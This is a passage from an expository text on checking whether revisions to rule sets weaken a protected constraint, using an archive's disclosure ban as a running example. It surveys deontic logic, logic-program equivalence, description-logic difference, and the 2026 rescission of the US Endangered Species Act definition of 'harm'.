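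The priority relation is part of the rule set, and changing it can weaken a ban even if nobody adds, deletes or rewords a rule. If the archive's rules contain both the ban and the auditors' permission, the result depends on which outranks the other.

| Priority | May an auditor disclose a sealed record? | Requests forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| The ban outranks the permission. | No | 6 |
| Neither outranks the other. | Nothing forbids it, but she has no express permission. | 4 |
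| The permission outranks the ban. | Yes, expressly | 4 |

Deleting the line "the ban prevails over any permission" therefore weakens the constraint. The result in the middle row also depends on the logic. An access policy that gives priority to denials would keep the ban in force in a tie, so the checker must account for the archive's tie-breaking rule.

Rules on the same side can also protect each other. Olivieri and colleagues allow different supporting rules to defeat different opposing rules. Suppose the archive bans disclosure of sealed records and separately bans disclosure of hospital records, all of which are sealed. One permission lets auditors disclose records, and another lets anyone with a court order do so. The general ban outranks the auditors' permission, and the hospital ban outranks the court-order permission. An auditor with a court order still may not disclose a hospital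 record, because each permission loses to one of the bans. An editor might delete the hospital ban as redundant, since the general ban already covers those records. No rule would then outrank the court-order permission, and the auditor could disclose the record.

### How the three drafts differ

All three drafts give the same answer to each of the archive's 24 requests, in which the person's role is always known and no other norm is in force, but they differ in other cases.

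| Situation | Condition draft | Override draft | Permission draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is known to be an auditor. | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Expressly permitted |
| The person is known not to be an auditor. | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Nobody has recorded the person's role. | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The person is an auditor, and a separate rule bans auditors from disclosing patient records. | Forbidden | Not forbidden, unless the separate rule has priority | Not forbidden, unless the separate rule has priority |

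The third row depends on what the reasoner must prove. The condition draft applies only to someone proven *not* to be an auditor. In this logic, failing to prove that she is an auditor doesn't prove that she isn't, so the ban doesn't apply when the role is blank. The other drafts exempt only someone proven to be an auditor, so the ban still applies when the role is blank. Someone who merges a ban and its exception into one sentence to tidy the wording can therefore weaken the rule in practice.

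In the fourth row, another rule covers the gap that the exemption opens. An exemption drafted as a condition is harmless here, because it switches off one ban and doesn't affect the other. But in this logic, a permission or a defeater opposes a conclusion regardless of which rule produced it. If "The ban on disclosure does not apply to auditors" is formalised as a defeater, it blocks every prohibition on disclosure that doesn't outrank it, even though the wording seems to refer to a single ban. The checker therefore has to confirm that the second rule still applies despite the exemption before accepting that it covers the gap.

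### Exceptions to exceptions

Adding an exception can also strengthen a rule set. Suppose the archive has adopted the permission draft and now adds "a suspended auditor may not disclose a sealed record", with priority over the permission. The rules now forbid more than before, but they are still weaker than the original ban because other auditors remain exempt. Deleting the rule on suspended auditors later would weaken the rules again. The checker therefore can't infer the direction of a change from whether an editor added or deleted an exception.

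For an exception to an exception to restore a ban, it has to be a prohibition itself. Olivieri and colleagues show why with a hospital's guidelines, whose rules run here from lowest to highest priority:

- Physicians must not give opioids to patients with a history of addiction.
- Physicians must give opioids to terminal cancer patients.
- Physicians with a moral objection may refuse to give opioids.

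When a physician with a moral objection treats a terminal patient who has a history of addiction, the permission to refuse cancels the physician's duty to give opioids. It doesn't revive the ban, so the physician may give them or not. To bring back the ban in such cases, the hospital would have had to say that physicians *must not* give opioids.

An authority can also try to rule out exceptions in advance. The same logic includes *meta-rules*, which are rules about other rules. The paper cites Article 27 of the Italian Constitution, under which no norm in the legal system may prescribe capital punishment. The archive's charter could similarly bar any rule that permits auditors to disclose sealed records. Such a meta-rule can block a rule based on its content, whatever the rule is called. It would probably not block a rule that permits "anyone who inspects the accounts" to disclose them, even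 if only auditors inspect the accounts, but you could find that exception by comparing what the rules forbid.

### Setting conflicting norms aside

Input/output logic has its own treatment of conflict, from *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001). Instead of asking which rule wins, *constrained output* sets aside as few norms as possible:

1. Take the facts and find the largest subsets of the norms whose output is consistent with them. A subset is "largest" here if adding any other norm would cause a clash.
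2. Compute the output of each subset.
3. Combine the outputs. The *skeptical* method keeps the obligations that every subset yields, and the *credulous* method keeps those that at least one subset yields.

In one example, a cottage owner must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if she has a dog, she must have a fence and a warning sign. Once she has a dog, the first norm must be dropped because it requires her not to have one. The second norm still applies, so she must have a fence and a sign.

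Makinson and van der Torre point out that the result changes if somebody splits the first norm into "no fence" and "no dog". "No dog" still conflicts with the facts, but "no fence" now conflicts only with the duty to have a fence. One of the two largest subsets requires no fence, and the other requires a fence and a sign. The skeptical output is only that she must have a sign if she has a fence, so a purely editorial change has removed her duty to have a fence.

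Merging norms can be just as damaging. A ban on fences survives the loss of a ban on dogs only if the two are separate norms, as with derogation. A checker that uses constrained output therefore has to treat a merger as a possible weakening and test cases where someone has already broken a rule.

Sun and Robaldo repeat an example in which an obligation disappears without any explicit exception. If Alice comes to dinner, the host must invite Bob, and if Bob comes, the host must invite Carol. Given that Alice is coming, the reusable system out3 yields duties to invite Bob and Carol. Now add a third norm: if Carol comes, Alice must not. All three norms together clash with the fact that Alice is coming, but any two of them are compatible with it. The first and second norms yield duties to invite Bob and Carol, the first and third yield only a duty to invite Bob, and the second and third yield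 no duty. The skeptical method keeps only the duties that every pair yields, so the host no longer has to invite anyone, not even Bob, whom the new norm doesn't mention.

Under the credulous method, the host still has to invite both, so a checker that uses it would report no loss. It is more sensible to use one method for both versions and report unresolved conflicts separately than to read the old rules credulously and the new ones skeptically. The mixed approach is very cautious, but it would report a loss even when the rules hadn't changed if they contained an unresolved conflict, as the dinner rules do.

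### When a rule extends to narrower conditions

Constrained output, in this basic form, doesn't give a specific norm priority over a general one. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* discusses another set of cottage rules: there must be no fence; if there is a cliff, there should be a fence; if there is a fence, it should be white. For a cottage by a cliff, the first two norms conflict and the skeptical method keeps neither. Presumably the drafter meant the cliff rule to override the ban on fences.

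Parent's 2026 paper addresses this as the *strengthening problem*. A general duty would be useless if it didn't extend to more specific conditions, since every actual situation has some further features. But if it always extended, there could be no exceptions. He lets one obligation override another if three conditions hold:

- What the two require is incompatible, given the background facts.
- The overriding obligation has the more specific condition.
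- It is possible to fulfil the general obligation while the specific condition holds.

The last condition separates exceptions from duties that apply after a violation. Suppose cottages may not have fences, except by a cliff, and any fence must be white. The cliff rule is an exception because a cottage by a cliff can still have no fence, and an owner who builds one there doesn't violate the ban. The rule about white fences is a secondary duty because it applies only to cottages that already have a fence. An owner with a white fence and no cliff still violates the ban.

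Parent then proves that an obligation extends to a narrower condition if no other obligation in the set overrides it and it can be fulfilled under that condition. These requirements are sufficient but not necessary. Once the ban on fences has one exception, the theorem no longer guarantees that the ban extends to any narrower condition, even one unrelated to cliffs. A checker that relied on the theorem alone would raise many false alarms.

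Parent's framework also avoids two errors that would confuse a checker. In the older semantics based on a single ranking of worlds, "don't eat with your fingers" and "if you are served asparagus, eat with your fingers" together entail that you ought not to be served asparagus. In an alternative account, the general duty disappears altogether once it has an exception, which logicians call the *drowning effect*. A checker would then report that the ban on eating with your fingers was gone, when only asparagus had become exempt. Parent ranks worlds both by how normal they are and by how good they are, and judges a duty by the most normal worlds where it could be met or broken. Being served asparagus is then unusual but not wrong, and the general duty survives for ordinary meals.

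### Testing rule sets with exceptions

One sound test moves the exceptions into the conditions before comparing anything. Parent rewrites each obligation (*a*, *x*) as

(*a* ∧ ¬*b*₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬*b*ₙ, *x*),

where *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the conditions of the obligations that override it. The cottage's ban on fences becomes "if there is no cliff, there must be no fence". He proves that a situation violates the original obligation, exceptions included, exactly when it makes the rewritten one false as a plain "if … then" statement. After rewriting both rule sets, the checker can compare their violation sets as before, because no rewritten norm overrides another.

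The checker has to rewrite the whole set after every revision, since one new rule can change the conditions of many old ones. Parent's version also covers only obligations that override other obligations, and he lists permissions as exceptions as a topic for future work. The same method gives the right result for the archive because its permission outranks the ban. The ban's condition becomes "the record is sealed and the person is not an auditor". Any exceptions to an exception have to go into the condition too. If suspended auditors lose their exemption, the ban must apply to sealed records unless the person is an auditor who is not suspended.

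This test assumes that every relevant fact is known. A second test allows for missing facts. It runs both rule sets on every possible set of facts, complete or incomplete, and compares the conclusions. When any of the four features of an archive request can be left blank, there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 sets of facts instead of 24. The 84 incomplete sets include the case of the sealed record whose requester has no recorded role, where the condition draft is weaker than the other two.

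### Agreement in every context

Computer scientists have developed the theory of such comparisons most fully for *logic programs*, which are lists of rules such as "disclosure is forbidden if the record is sealed and the person is not an auditor". Here "not" means that nothing establishes that the person is an auditor. A program's *answer sets*, also called stable models, are the sets of conclusions that its rules support without circular reasoning.

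Comparing the answer sets of two programs as they stand is not enough. "Disclosure is forbidden if the record is sealed" and the version that exempts auditors have the same answer set, which is empty, because neither program contains a fact for its rule to act on. The difference appears only after someone adds the facts that a record is sealed and the person is an auditor. Two stricter relations take such additions into account:

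- Two programs are *strongly equivalent* if they have the same answer sets after anyone adds the same rules to both, whatever those rules are. The standard source is Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde (2001), in *Strongly equivalent logic programs*.
- Two programs are *uniformly equivalent* if they have the same answer sets after anyone adds the same facts to both. Eiter and Fink (2003), in *Uniform Equivalence of Logic Programs under the Stable Model Semantics*, adapted this older idea to programs with exceptions.

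Uniform equivalence suits a finished rule book that will only receive new cases, while strong equivalence suits a clause that goes into a larger rule book, or one that people will keep amending. Turner notes in *Strong Equivalence Made Easy* that strong equivalence lets an editor prove a local change correct without considering the whole program.

One of Eiter and Fink's abstract examples, restated here for an archive, separates the two relations. One program has a rule that seals a record if the donor register doesn't list it and another that seals it if the donor register does. The other program has the same two rules for the court register. Whatever the facts, both programs seal every record, so they are uniformly equivalent. Suppose each program then gains a rule that the donor register lists every sealed record. The court-register program still has an answer set, because nothing shows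 that the court register lists the record, so the program seals it and the donor register lists it. The donor-register program has no answer set. If the register doesn't list the record, the program seals it, and so the register must list it. If the register does list it, the listing and the sealing have only each other as support.

To test strong equivalence directly, a checker would have to try every possible addition. Lifschitz and colleagues found a way round this by showing that two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they are equivalent in the *logic of here-and-there*, which is monotonic. In the version that Eiter and Fink use, the checker looks at pairs of sets (*X*, *Y*), with *X* contained in *Y*:

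1. Treat *Y* as a guess at everything that is true, and check that it satisfies the program.
2. Delete each rule with a "not" condition that *Y* contradicts, and remove the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.
3. Check that *X* satisfies the simplified program.

Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when the same pairs pass for both. Let *X* be empty and let *Y* contain "the record is sealed" and "the donor register lists it". The donor-register program then simplifies to "seal the record if the donor register lists it", which the empty set satisfies. The court-register program simplifies to "seal the record", which the empty set doesn't satisfy, so the two programs aren't strongly equivalent. For uniform equivalence of finite programs, the checker keeps a passing pair only if *X* equals *Y* or no set strictly between *X* and *Y* also passes with *Y*. This removes the pair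 with the empty set, because a larger *X* containing "the record is sealed" also passes. The remaining pairs are the same for both programs, so they are uniformly equivalent.

Both relations are symmetric, but a checker only needs to know whether the new rules are *at least as strong* as the old ones. Eiter and Fink also provide a one-way test. If every pair retained for the new program satisfies an old rule, that rule holds in all the new program's answer sets, whatever facts anyone adds. The archive's old rule, "disclosure is forbidden if the record is sealed", fails this test against the version that exempts auditors. In general, failing the test doesn't prove that the change weakened the rule, because a rule can fail and still hold under all facts.

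*A Denotational Semantics for Equilibrium Logic* (2015) studies *strong entailment*, a one-way relation for added rules. If the new text strongly entails the old, then in any surrounding program, every answer set of the new version is also an answer set of the old version. Whatever held in all the old answer sets therefore holds in all the new ones. For example, an editor can replace "the clerk or the registrar attends" with two rules: the clerk attends if the registrar doesn't, and the registrar attends if the clerk doesn't. But the new version may have no answer sets. If other rules make each attend whenever the other does, both attend under the old text, but the new text has no answer set. Every conclusion then holds trivially, so the checker needs the same consistency test as for conflicting duties.

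A checker cares about a program's conclusions rather than its answer sets. Fandinno, Pearce and colleagues found in *Comparing the Reasoning Capabilities of Equilibrium Theories and Answer Set Programs* (2022) that comparing programs by what people can infer from them mostly gives the same relations as comparing them by answer sets. Priorities are less settled. In *Strong Equivalence for Logic Programs with Preferences* (2005), Faber and Konczak extended strong equivalence to ranked rules under several accounts of how rankings work. These accounts relate to one another quite differently under strong equivalence than they do when compared by answer sets, so the checker has to use the same account as the archive's software.

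### Who, where and when

A rule's scope is a condition on the people, places and times it covers. Amendment 3 limits the archive's ban on disclosing sealed records to staff, which changes the pair (sealed, no disclosure) to (sealed and the person is staff, no disclosure). A contractor who discloses a sealed record is a counterexample, because the disclosure breaks the original rule but not the amended one.

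Exemptions and narrower scopes differ in how they apply to newcomers. If an archive has only staff and auditors, "no one except an auditor may disclose records" and "no member of staff may disclose records" forbid the same disclosures. If the archive later takes on contractors, only the first rule bars them from disclosing records. An authority that expects new roles should prefer a general ban with listed exceptions.

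A limit on place works the same way, provided the checker can represent the place. Suppose the trustees limit the ban to disclosures in the reading room. None of the archive's four features records where a disclosure happens, so the checker needs a fifth, which doubles the list to 48 requests. The original ban forbids 12 of these and the revised one forbids six. For example, a clerk may now read a sealed record aloud over the telephone from home. Opening hours can also be a feature of each request, as long as the order of events doesn't matter.

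A narrower scope is harmless if the other rules cover what it leaves out. Suppose the trustees adopt amendment 3 and add "no visitor may disclose any record", where visitors are auditors and contractors. The new rules forbid two disclosures by staff and eight by visitors. These ten include all six of the original prohibitions, so the constraint is intact. The constraint may be less secure against later amendments, though. If the original ban outranked all permissions and the new rule on visitors doesn't, a later permission for contractors would take effect, whereas the original ban would have blocked it. Comparing the two versions under added rules and priorities would reveal this difference, which wouldn't show up in a comparison under every set of facts.

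A scope can also be so narrow that it covers nothing. "No member of the night staff may disclose a sealed record" still reads like a ban, but it forbids nothing in an archive that employs no night staff. A checker given the staffing arrangements as a background fact will find that all six prohibitions are gone.

An empty scope is a bigger problem in the protected constraint itself. If the trustees ask the checker to protect the rule about night staff, every revision passes because that rule forbids nothing. Before relying on a pass, the checker should find at least one possible request that the constraint forbids.

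## Redefined terms

Amendment 2 adds the registrar's mark to the definition of "sealed" without changing the wording of the archive's ban. This still removes half of the protection, because anyone may now disclose a patient's record that the registrar hasn't marked.

A checker that compared only the norms would find the same sentence in both versions and pass the revision. It has to compare each version's norms together with that version's definitions to catch the weakened constraint.

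### Rules about what counts as what

The philosopher John Searle separated regulative rules, which govern things people could do anyway, such as driving, from constitutive rules, which make new kinds of action possible, such as checkmating an opponent in chess. He gave constitutive rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a red stamp on the cover counts as the registrar's mark in the archive but may mean nothing in the hospital next door.

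In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalized "counts as" as a relation that holds within a particular institution, in order to explain institutional power. If the registrar's stamp counts as a seal, she can seal a record, but a visitor who borrows the stamp can't. A new definition can therefore change who controls a protection as well as what it covers. Under the original definition, a record that names a patient is sealed whatever the staff do. Under amendment 2, the registrar decides whether to seal each record, and she can leave one unprotected by never stamping it.

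Davide Grossi and Jones later surveyed the competing accounts of "counts as". The simplest treats it as classification, so that within the institution every X is a Y. A checker can work with this account, but it classifies in one direction only. "Cars count as vehicles" leaves open whether bicycles do, whereas "'vehicle' means a car or a lorry" excludes them. So the checker needs information on whether a list of counts-as rules is complete. If someone deletes "cars count as vehicles" from a complete list, a ban on vehicles no longer covers cars. If the list only gave examples, cars may still be vehicles in the ordinary sense, but the rules no longer guarantee it. The revision fails an entailment test in both cases.

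### Unfolding the definitions

The basic method is to *unfold* the definitions before comparing anything:

1. Choose a *base vocabulary* of terms that both versions take as given, such as "names a patient" and "bears the registrar's mark".
2. In the old norms, replace every defined term with its old definition, and repeat until only base terms remain.
3. Do the same with the new norms and the new definitions.
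4. Compare the violation sets of the two results.

For amendment 2, this gives:

- **Old:** No one may disclose a record that names a patient.
- **New:** No one may disclose a record that names a patient and bears the registrar's mark.

The new ban has a stricter condition, so it is weaker, and a contractor who discloses an unmarked patient record is a counterexample.

The checker must unfold the protected constraint with the *old* definitions. If it used the new ones, it would compare the new ban with itself and pass every redefinition, even one that made "sealed" mean "both marked and unmarked", which nothing can be.

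Narrowing a definition can weaken one norm that uses the term and strengthen another. Suppose the archive must also publish every record that is *not* sealed. Amendment 2 narrows the ban on disclosure but widens this duty, so the archive must now publish unmarked patient records that it previously had to keep closed. Unfolding reveals both effects because it replaces the term with its definition everywhere, including after a "not" or inside an exception.

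Redefining one term can also change what other terms cover. If a "restricted room" is one that holds a sealed record, amendment 2 opens some rooms to visitors, although nobody edited the definition of "restricted room". Gonçalves, Parsia and Sattler (2012) distinguish terms that a change affects directly, such as "sealed" here, from those it affects indirectly, such as "restricted room". They note that even finding the affected terms is often difficult.

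### Where unfolding fails

Some definitions are circular. Konev, Ludwig and colleagues (2014), in *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL*, call a set of definitions *acyclic* if repeatedly replacing defined terms with their definitions eventually stops. Their example of a cyclic set includes the statement that every mother has a mother who is herself a mother, so each replacement of "mother" brings the word back.

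An archive that wants to protect letters discussing patients' files might use a circular definition, in which a record is sealed if and only if it names a patient or cites a sealed record. Unfolding this produces "names a patient, or cites a record that names a patient, or cites a record that cites a record that names a patient", and so on without end. A clerk can still classify most records by following the citations. But suppose two letters cite only each other and neither names a patient. The definition is satisfied if both are sealed, since each then cites a sealed record, but it is also satisfied if neither is. Logicians usually settle such cases by choosing either the smallest set of sealed records that satisfies the definition, which leaves both letters unsealed, or the largest, which seals both. The archive probably meant the smallest, but either works for a comparison if the checker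 uses the same one for both versions.

Other terms have no definition, and Konev and colleagues call these *primitive*. If "sealed" is primitive in both versions, the checker can treat it as a base term. Its verdict will then hold whatever "sealed" means, as long as it means the same thing in both.

That assumption fails when a revision deletes a definition. The checker could expand "sealed" in the old ban to "names a patient", but the word is undefined in the new ban and might cover every record or none. The checker can no longer prove that patient records are protected, so it should fail the revision and return an unsealed patient record as a counterexample. This finding is weaker than the one for amendment 2, because staff may keep using the word in the old way, in which case no record loses protection.

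A partial definition can look like a full one. If the trustees change "a sealed record is one that names a patient" to "a sealed record must name a patient", the new sentence still prevents records that don't name a patient from counting as sealed, but it no longer guarantees that records that do name one are sealed.

Unfolding also fails when the revision replaces the base vocabulary. Suppose the archive stops noting whether a record names a patient and instead gives each record a privacy code from 0 to 5. The new ban covers records with code 4 or 5. No definition connects the codes to patients, so the checker needs the extra premise that every record that names a patient has code 4 or 5. With this premise, the new ban entails the old one. The converse, that every record with code 4 or 5 names a patient, would not help, since a record that names a patient might still have code 2. The needed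 premise is a factual claim about how clerks assign codes, and it can become false if a new clerk assigns them differently.

### Consequences gained and lost

People who maintain large terminologies face the same problem on a larger scale. SNOMED CT, a medical terminology, has more than 300,000 terms, and its editors have to know what a new version changes. They can use *description logic*, a family of logics for writing definitions that a computer can reason about.

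Konev and colleagues distinguish three ways of comparing versions, which give different results for amendment 2:

- A *syntactic* comparison finds five added words, "and bears the registrar's mark".
- A *structural* comparison finds that the definition of "sealed" has an extra condition.
- A *logical* comparison finds that "every record that names a patient is sealed" no longer follows, and that "every sealed record is marked" now does.

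The *logical difference* between two versions is the set of statements that follow from one but not the other, within a vocabulary that the user chooses. Konev, Walther and Wolter showed how to compute it efficiently for EL, a simple description logic without "or" or "not", in *The Logical Difference Problem for Description Logic Terminologies*. The set is usually infinite. If "every record that names a patient is sealed" no longer follows, neither does "every record that names a patient and cites a map is sealed", nor "every record that names a patient and cites a record that cites a map is sealed", and so on. The program therefore returns a short list of terms that represents the whole difference.

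An older test, from classical logic, is whether a larger set of statements is a *conservative extension* of a smaller one, meaning that it adds no consequences in the smaller set's vocabulary. Ordinary definitions of new words pass this test. For example, if the archive introduces the word "closed" and defines it as "names a patient", nothing new follows about patients or anything else the archive could already describe.

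Suppose a second editor, unaware of the first, defines "closed" as "over a hundred years old". Together the two definitions imply that a record names a patient exactly when it is over a hundred years old. This claim uses only the old vocabulary and is false, so the extension isn't conservative. When checking for weakening, the checker would then treat a recent record that names a patient as impossible and would never return one as a counterexample. New definitions should therefore pass the test for conservativeness before anyone relies on a finding that nothing has become weaker.

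But the conservative-extension test can't detect weakening, because it checks for new consequences and weakening a ban removes old ones. In description logic, deleting a statement never creates a consequence, so an editor could delete every definition in the archive and still pass the test. To detect a loss, the checker has to test whether the old version's consequences still follow from the new version.

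| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Do the new definitions add claims about the old terms? | Conservative extension: every consequence of the new version in the old vocabulary already followed from the old version. |
| Has the revision lost anything? | One-way entailment: every consequence of the old version in the chosen vocabulary still follows from the new version. |
| Can either version replace the other? | *Inseparability*: the one-way test succeeds in both directions. |
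| What exactly has changed? | Logical difference, computed in both directions. |

In *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018) treat conservative extension as a special case of inseparability, in which the new version contains all of the old one and the two are compared using the old version's vocabulary. They point out that comparisons between versions often meet neither condition, since editors delete and rewrite as well as add.

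The choice of vocabulary matters as much as the direction. For example, the archive's ban can be written as the statement "every sealed record is undisclosable". "Undisclosable" is a status that the rules assign, so a leak doesn't make the statement false. The old and new versions both contain this statement, but they define "sealed" differently.

| Vocabulary | Example of a lost consequence | Example of a gained consequence |
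|---|---|---|
| sealed, undisclosable | None | None |
| names a patient, marked, undisclosable | Every record that names a patient is undisclosable. | None |
| All four terms | Every record that names a patient is sealed. | Every sealed record is marked. |

The versions look identical when compared using only "sealed" and "undisclosable", so a reader who checks the ban but skips the definitions will miss the change. Replacing "sealed" with the base terms reveals that half the protection has gone. The revision still has no new consequences in those terms, so a test for new consequences would approve it. Using all four terms also shows the change in the definition, but "every sealed record is marked" does not give anyone stronger protection.

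Konev, Ludwig and Wolter present working software for this in *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*. It compares acyclic terminologies in a version of EL, and they tested it on versions of a cancer terminology from the US National Cancer Institute. It wouldn't accept the example as written, because each term in such a terminology may stand on the left of only one statement, and the archive uses "sealed" there twice, once in the definition and once in the ban. A user could compare just the two definitions and then work out how the loss affects the ban. Richer description logics lift such restrictions, but for some of them the difference becomes undecidable, as Gonçalves, Parsia and Sattler note.

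A logical comparison also ignores things that editors may care about, such as comments and drafting style, so Konev and colleagues regard it as a complement to structural comparison.

### Changed facts behind unchanged rules

Amendment 2 bans disclosure only of records that carry the registrar's mark. Suppose the registrar has marked every record that names a patient. A trustee could then truthfully tell patients that the amendment removes protection from none of the archive's current files. But if a new registrar takes the mark off 400 of those files six months later, anyone may disclose them, even though nobody has edited a rule or a definition since the amendment.

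Botoeva and colleagues distinguish two kinds of comparison that would give different results here. The first compares definitions across all possible data. Amendment 2 fails it immediately, because a record could name a patient and have no mark. The second includes the data in each version. Amendment 2 passes it on the day of the vote, and the loss of the 400 files shows up later if somebody runs the comparison again. An archive needs the first comparison for changes to its rules and the second for changes to its files.

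Changing who belongs to a group can have the same effect. Under the auditor exemption, the trustees could let every clerk disclose sealed records by adding all the clerks to the audit team, without changing the wording of the rule book.

Classification lists in law have similar effects. The US Endangered Species Act protects species that the government has listed. According to Law360's *Texas Judge OKs Deal Cutting Lizard's ESA Listing*, a federal judge approved a settlement in which the US Fish and Wildlife Service agreed to scrap its listing of the dunes sagebrush lizard as endangered. When a species is removed from the list, the ban on harming endangered animals no longer covers it, even though the wording of the ban hasn't changed.

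The listing was itself a rule the agency had adopted, but it works like a fact for someone applying the ban. A checker doesn't need to settle which it is. The comparison should cover the rules and any list, stamp or roster that an official can change by decision, and treat everything else as background. Alternatively, the authority can protect the list with a separate norm, such as "no one may remove the mark from a record that names a patient".

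### The US definition of "harm"

The government also changed a definition under the Endangered Species Act, which forbids people to "take" an endangered animal. The Act defines "take" with ten verbs, including "hunt", "kill" and "harm", but it doesn't define "harm". The Fish and Wildlife Service supplied a definition by regulation in 1975 and narrowed it in 1981, because the first version might have covered changes to habitat that injured no animal. From 1981, "harm" meant an act that actually kills or injures wildlife. This could include significant habitat damage that killed or injured animals by seriously impairing behaviour such as breeding, feeding or sheltering. The National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a similar definition in 1999.

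In April 2025 the two agencies proposed to rescind both definitions. After receiving about 358,000 comments, they published the final rule, *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Rescinding the Definition of "Harm"* (2026), in the Federal Register in July 2026. It took effect on 14 September 2026, and the agencies did not replace the old definitions.

Under the old rules, "take" includes "harm", and "harm" means an act that actually kills or injures wildlife. The new rules do not define "harm", but the agencies explained that they now follow the view of Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented when the Supreme Court upheld the old definition in 1995. He read a taking as an act "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal".

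This reading reaches beyond habitat. The day the rule took effect, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service sent staff a memo on how to apply it, which the Center for Biological Diversity quotes in *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026). The memo gives two cases that would serve as counterexamples:

- A ship that accidentally hits a whale hasn't taken it.
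- Someone who fells a tree with bats roosting in it hasn't taken the bats, unless the purpose was to kill or capture them.

Both acts can kill animals, which is what the old definition of "harm" required. "Kill" is still one of the ten verbs, but the memo applies the requirement of purpose to "take" as a whole, so it narrows all ten verbs, not only "harm". A checker that tracked only the deleted definition would miss this. Stateline's *Trump Administration Says Developers, Loggers Can Kill Endangered Species* (2026) reports that the memo took the rollback much further than the government had told the public, although the final rule had already quoted Scalia's test.

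The Department of the Interior (2026) opened its announcement by saying that the Act's protections remain. In the final rule, the agencies argue that the old definition was unlawful from the start, because Congress dealt with habitat in other parts of the Act. One of those parts, section 7, still bars federal agencies from authorising, funding or carrying out projects likely to destroy critical habitat. Another lets the government buy land for conservation. The agencies accept that private parties will no longer need a permit to modify habitat where they needed one before.

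Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 9 September. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2026) describes the rule as eliminating well-established protections for habitat. It also argues that if a taking had to be purposeful, the permits Congress created in 1982 for takings "incidental to, and not the purpose of" a lawful activity would make no sense. The agencies give the example of a fishing crew that inevitably catches an endangered species along with the one it wants. That example fits the word "incidental", but it is hard to reconcile with a test that requires an act aimed at a particular animal.

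Section 7 covers only part of the gap. It doesn't apply to a landowner who clears nesting trees on private land without a federal permit or federal money. If the clearing kills endangered birds but wasn't done for that purpose, it counts as a taking under the old definition but not under the agencies' new reading. So the rules the agencies apply have become weaker, as their concession about permits confirms. Whether the law itself has become weaker depends on what the Act meant all along.

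| What "harm" means in the Act | Did the old rules forbid fatal habitat damage? | Do the new rules forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| It includes fatal habitat damage, as the states argue. | Yes | Yes, but the agencies no longer apply the ban. |
| It covers only acts aimed at an animal, as the agencies argue. | Only through a regulation that exceeded the Act | No |
| It leaves the agencies a choice. | Yes | No |

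If the states are right, the Act still forbids the landowner's clearance, but the ban is no longer enforced and permits are no longer required. If the agencies are right, the revision is weaker than the regulations people followed for decades but equivalent to the Act. The law becomes weaker only if the Act left the matter open. A checker can compute the result in each row, but a court has to decide which row applies.

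No court had done so by mid-October. *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition* (Fortozo, 2026) reports that on 7 October the Justice Department asked for judgment without trial in four of the cases, in California and South Carolina. All four depend on whether a taking requires a purposeful act against a particular animal.

### Terms whose meaning people dispute

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car, and looking up "vehicle" in a dictionary won't settle the question. Hart called this feature of general terms *open texture*, a phrase he borrowed from Friedrich Waismann. Hart thought rule-makers couldn't remove it because they can't foresee every case.

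Even the archive's basic terms have borderline cases. Suppose a letter describes the illness of "the mayor's youngest daughter" without giving her name. The letter names a patient on a wide reading, because anyone in town could identify her, but not on a narrow reading that requires her actual name. A checker can't determine which reading is correct, but it can run the comparison once for each, using the same reading for the old rules and the new.

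| New definition of "sealed" | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Names a patient and bears the registrar's mark | Weaker | Weaker |
| Contains a patient's written name | Equivalent | Weaker |
| Names a patient or bears the registrar's mark | Stronger | Stronger |

The trustees can reject the first definition and accept the last without settling the dispute. For "contains a patient's written name", the checker should return the letter about the mayor's daughter, along with the question of whether the old ban covered it. An editor might have meant this change only as a clarification, and it is one if the old ban is read narrowly.

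Juliano Maranhão and Giovanni Sartor have modelled legal interpretation with constitutive rules, and they assess rival interpretations by the values each would promote or damage. A checker does not need to weigh values, but it can use constitutive rules. Suppose the archive writes down its interpretation as a rule: "a record that identifies a patient counts as naming that patient". If someone later changes this rule, the checker can compare the two versions as it would for any other revision. If the interpretation is only a habit among the staff, it can change without leaving anything to compare.

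A change in who interprets a term can matter as much as a change in its definition. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 and told courts to look for the single best reading. The agencies relied on that decision when they dropped their definition of "harm" under the Endangered Species Act, although the wording of the Act had not changed. An archive would make the same kind of change if it moved disputes about the word "patient" from an independent registrar to the trustees. The checker would detect this only if the protected constraint covered the power to interpret.

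Running the comparison once per reading protects only against the readings that somebody has listed, and Hart's point was that no list will anticipate every new case. Some results hold under any reading, though. For example, "names a patient or bears the registrar's mark" covers everything that "names a patient" covers. The checker can prove this by treating the disputed phrase as a primitive term, and the proof will hold even for letters nobody foresaw, as long as the interpreter reads the phrase the same way in both versions.

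## Rules about time

So far, the archive's duty to inform a patient after a disclosure has had no deadline. Suppose the rules now require staff to notify the patient within three days, and the trustees propose extending the deadline to five. Whether staff comply depends on what happens over several days, so the checker has to compare traces instead of single requests. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is the usual language for stating such rules precisely.

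### Always, eventually, next and until

In LTL a trace is an infinite sequence of states. Let each state stand for one day, and let it record whether staff disclosed a record that day (*d*) and whether they sent the patient a notice (*n*). LTL adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- X*p* ("next"): *p* holds on the following day.
- F*p* ("eventually"): *p* holds today or on some later day.
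- G*p* ("always"): *p* holds today and on every later day.
- *p* U *q* ("until"): *q* holds today or on some later day, and *p* holds on every day before that.

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) start from "next" and "until" and define the other two operators, F*p* as "true until *p*" and G*p* as ¬F¬*p*.

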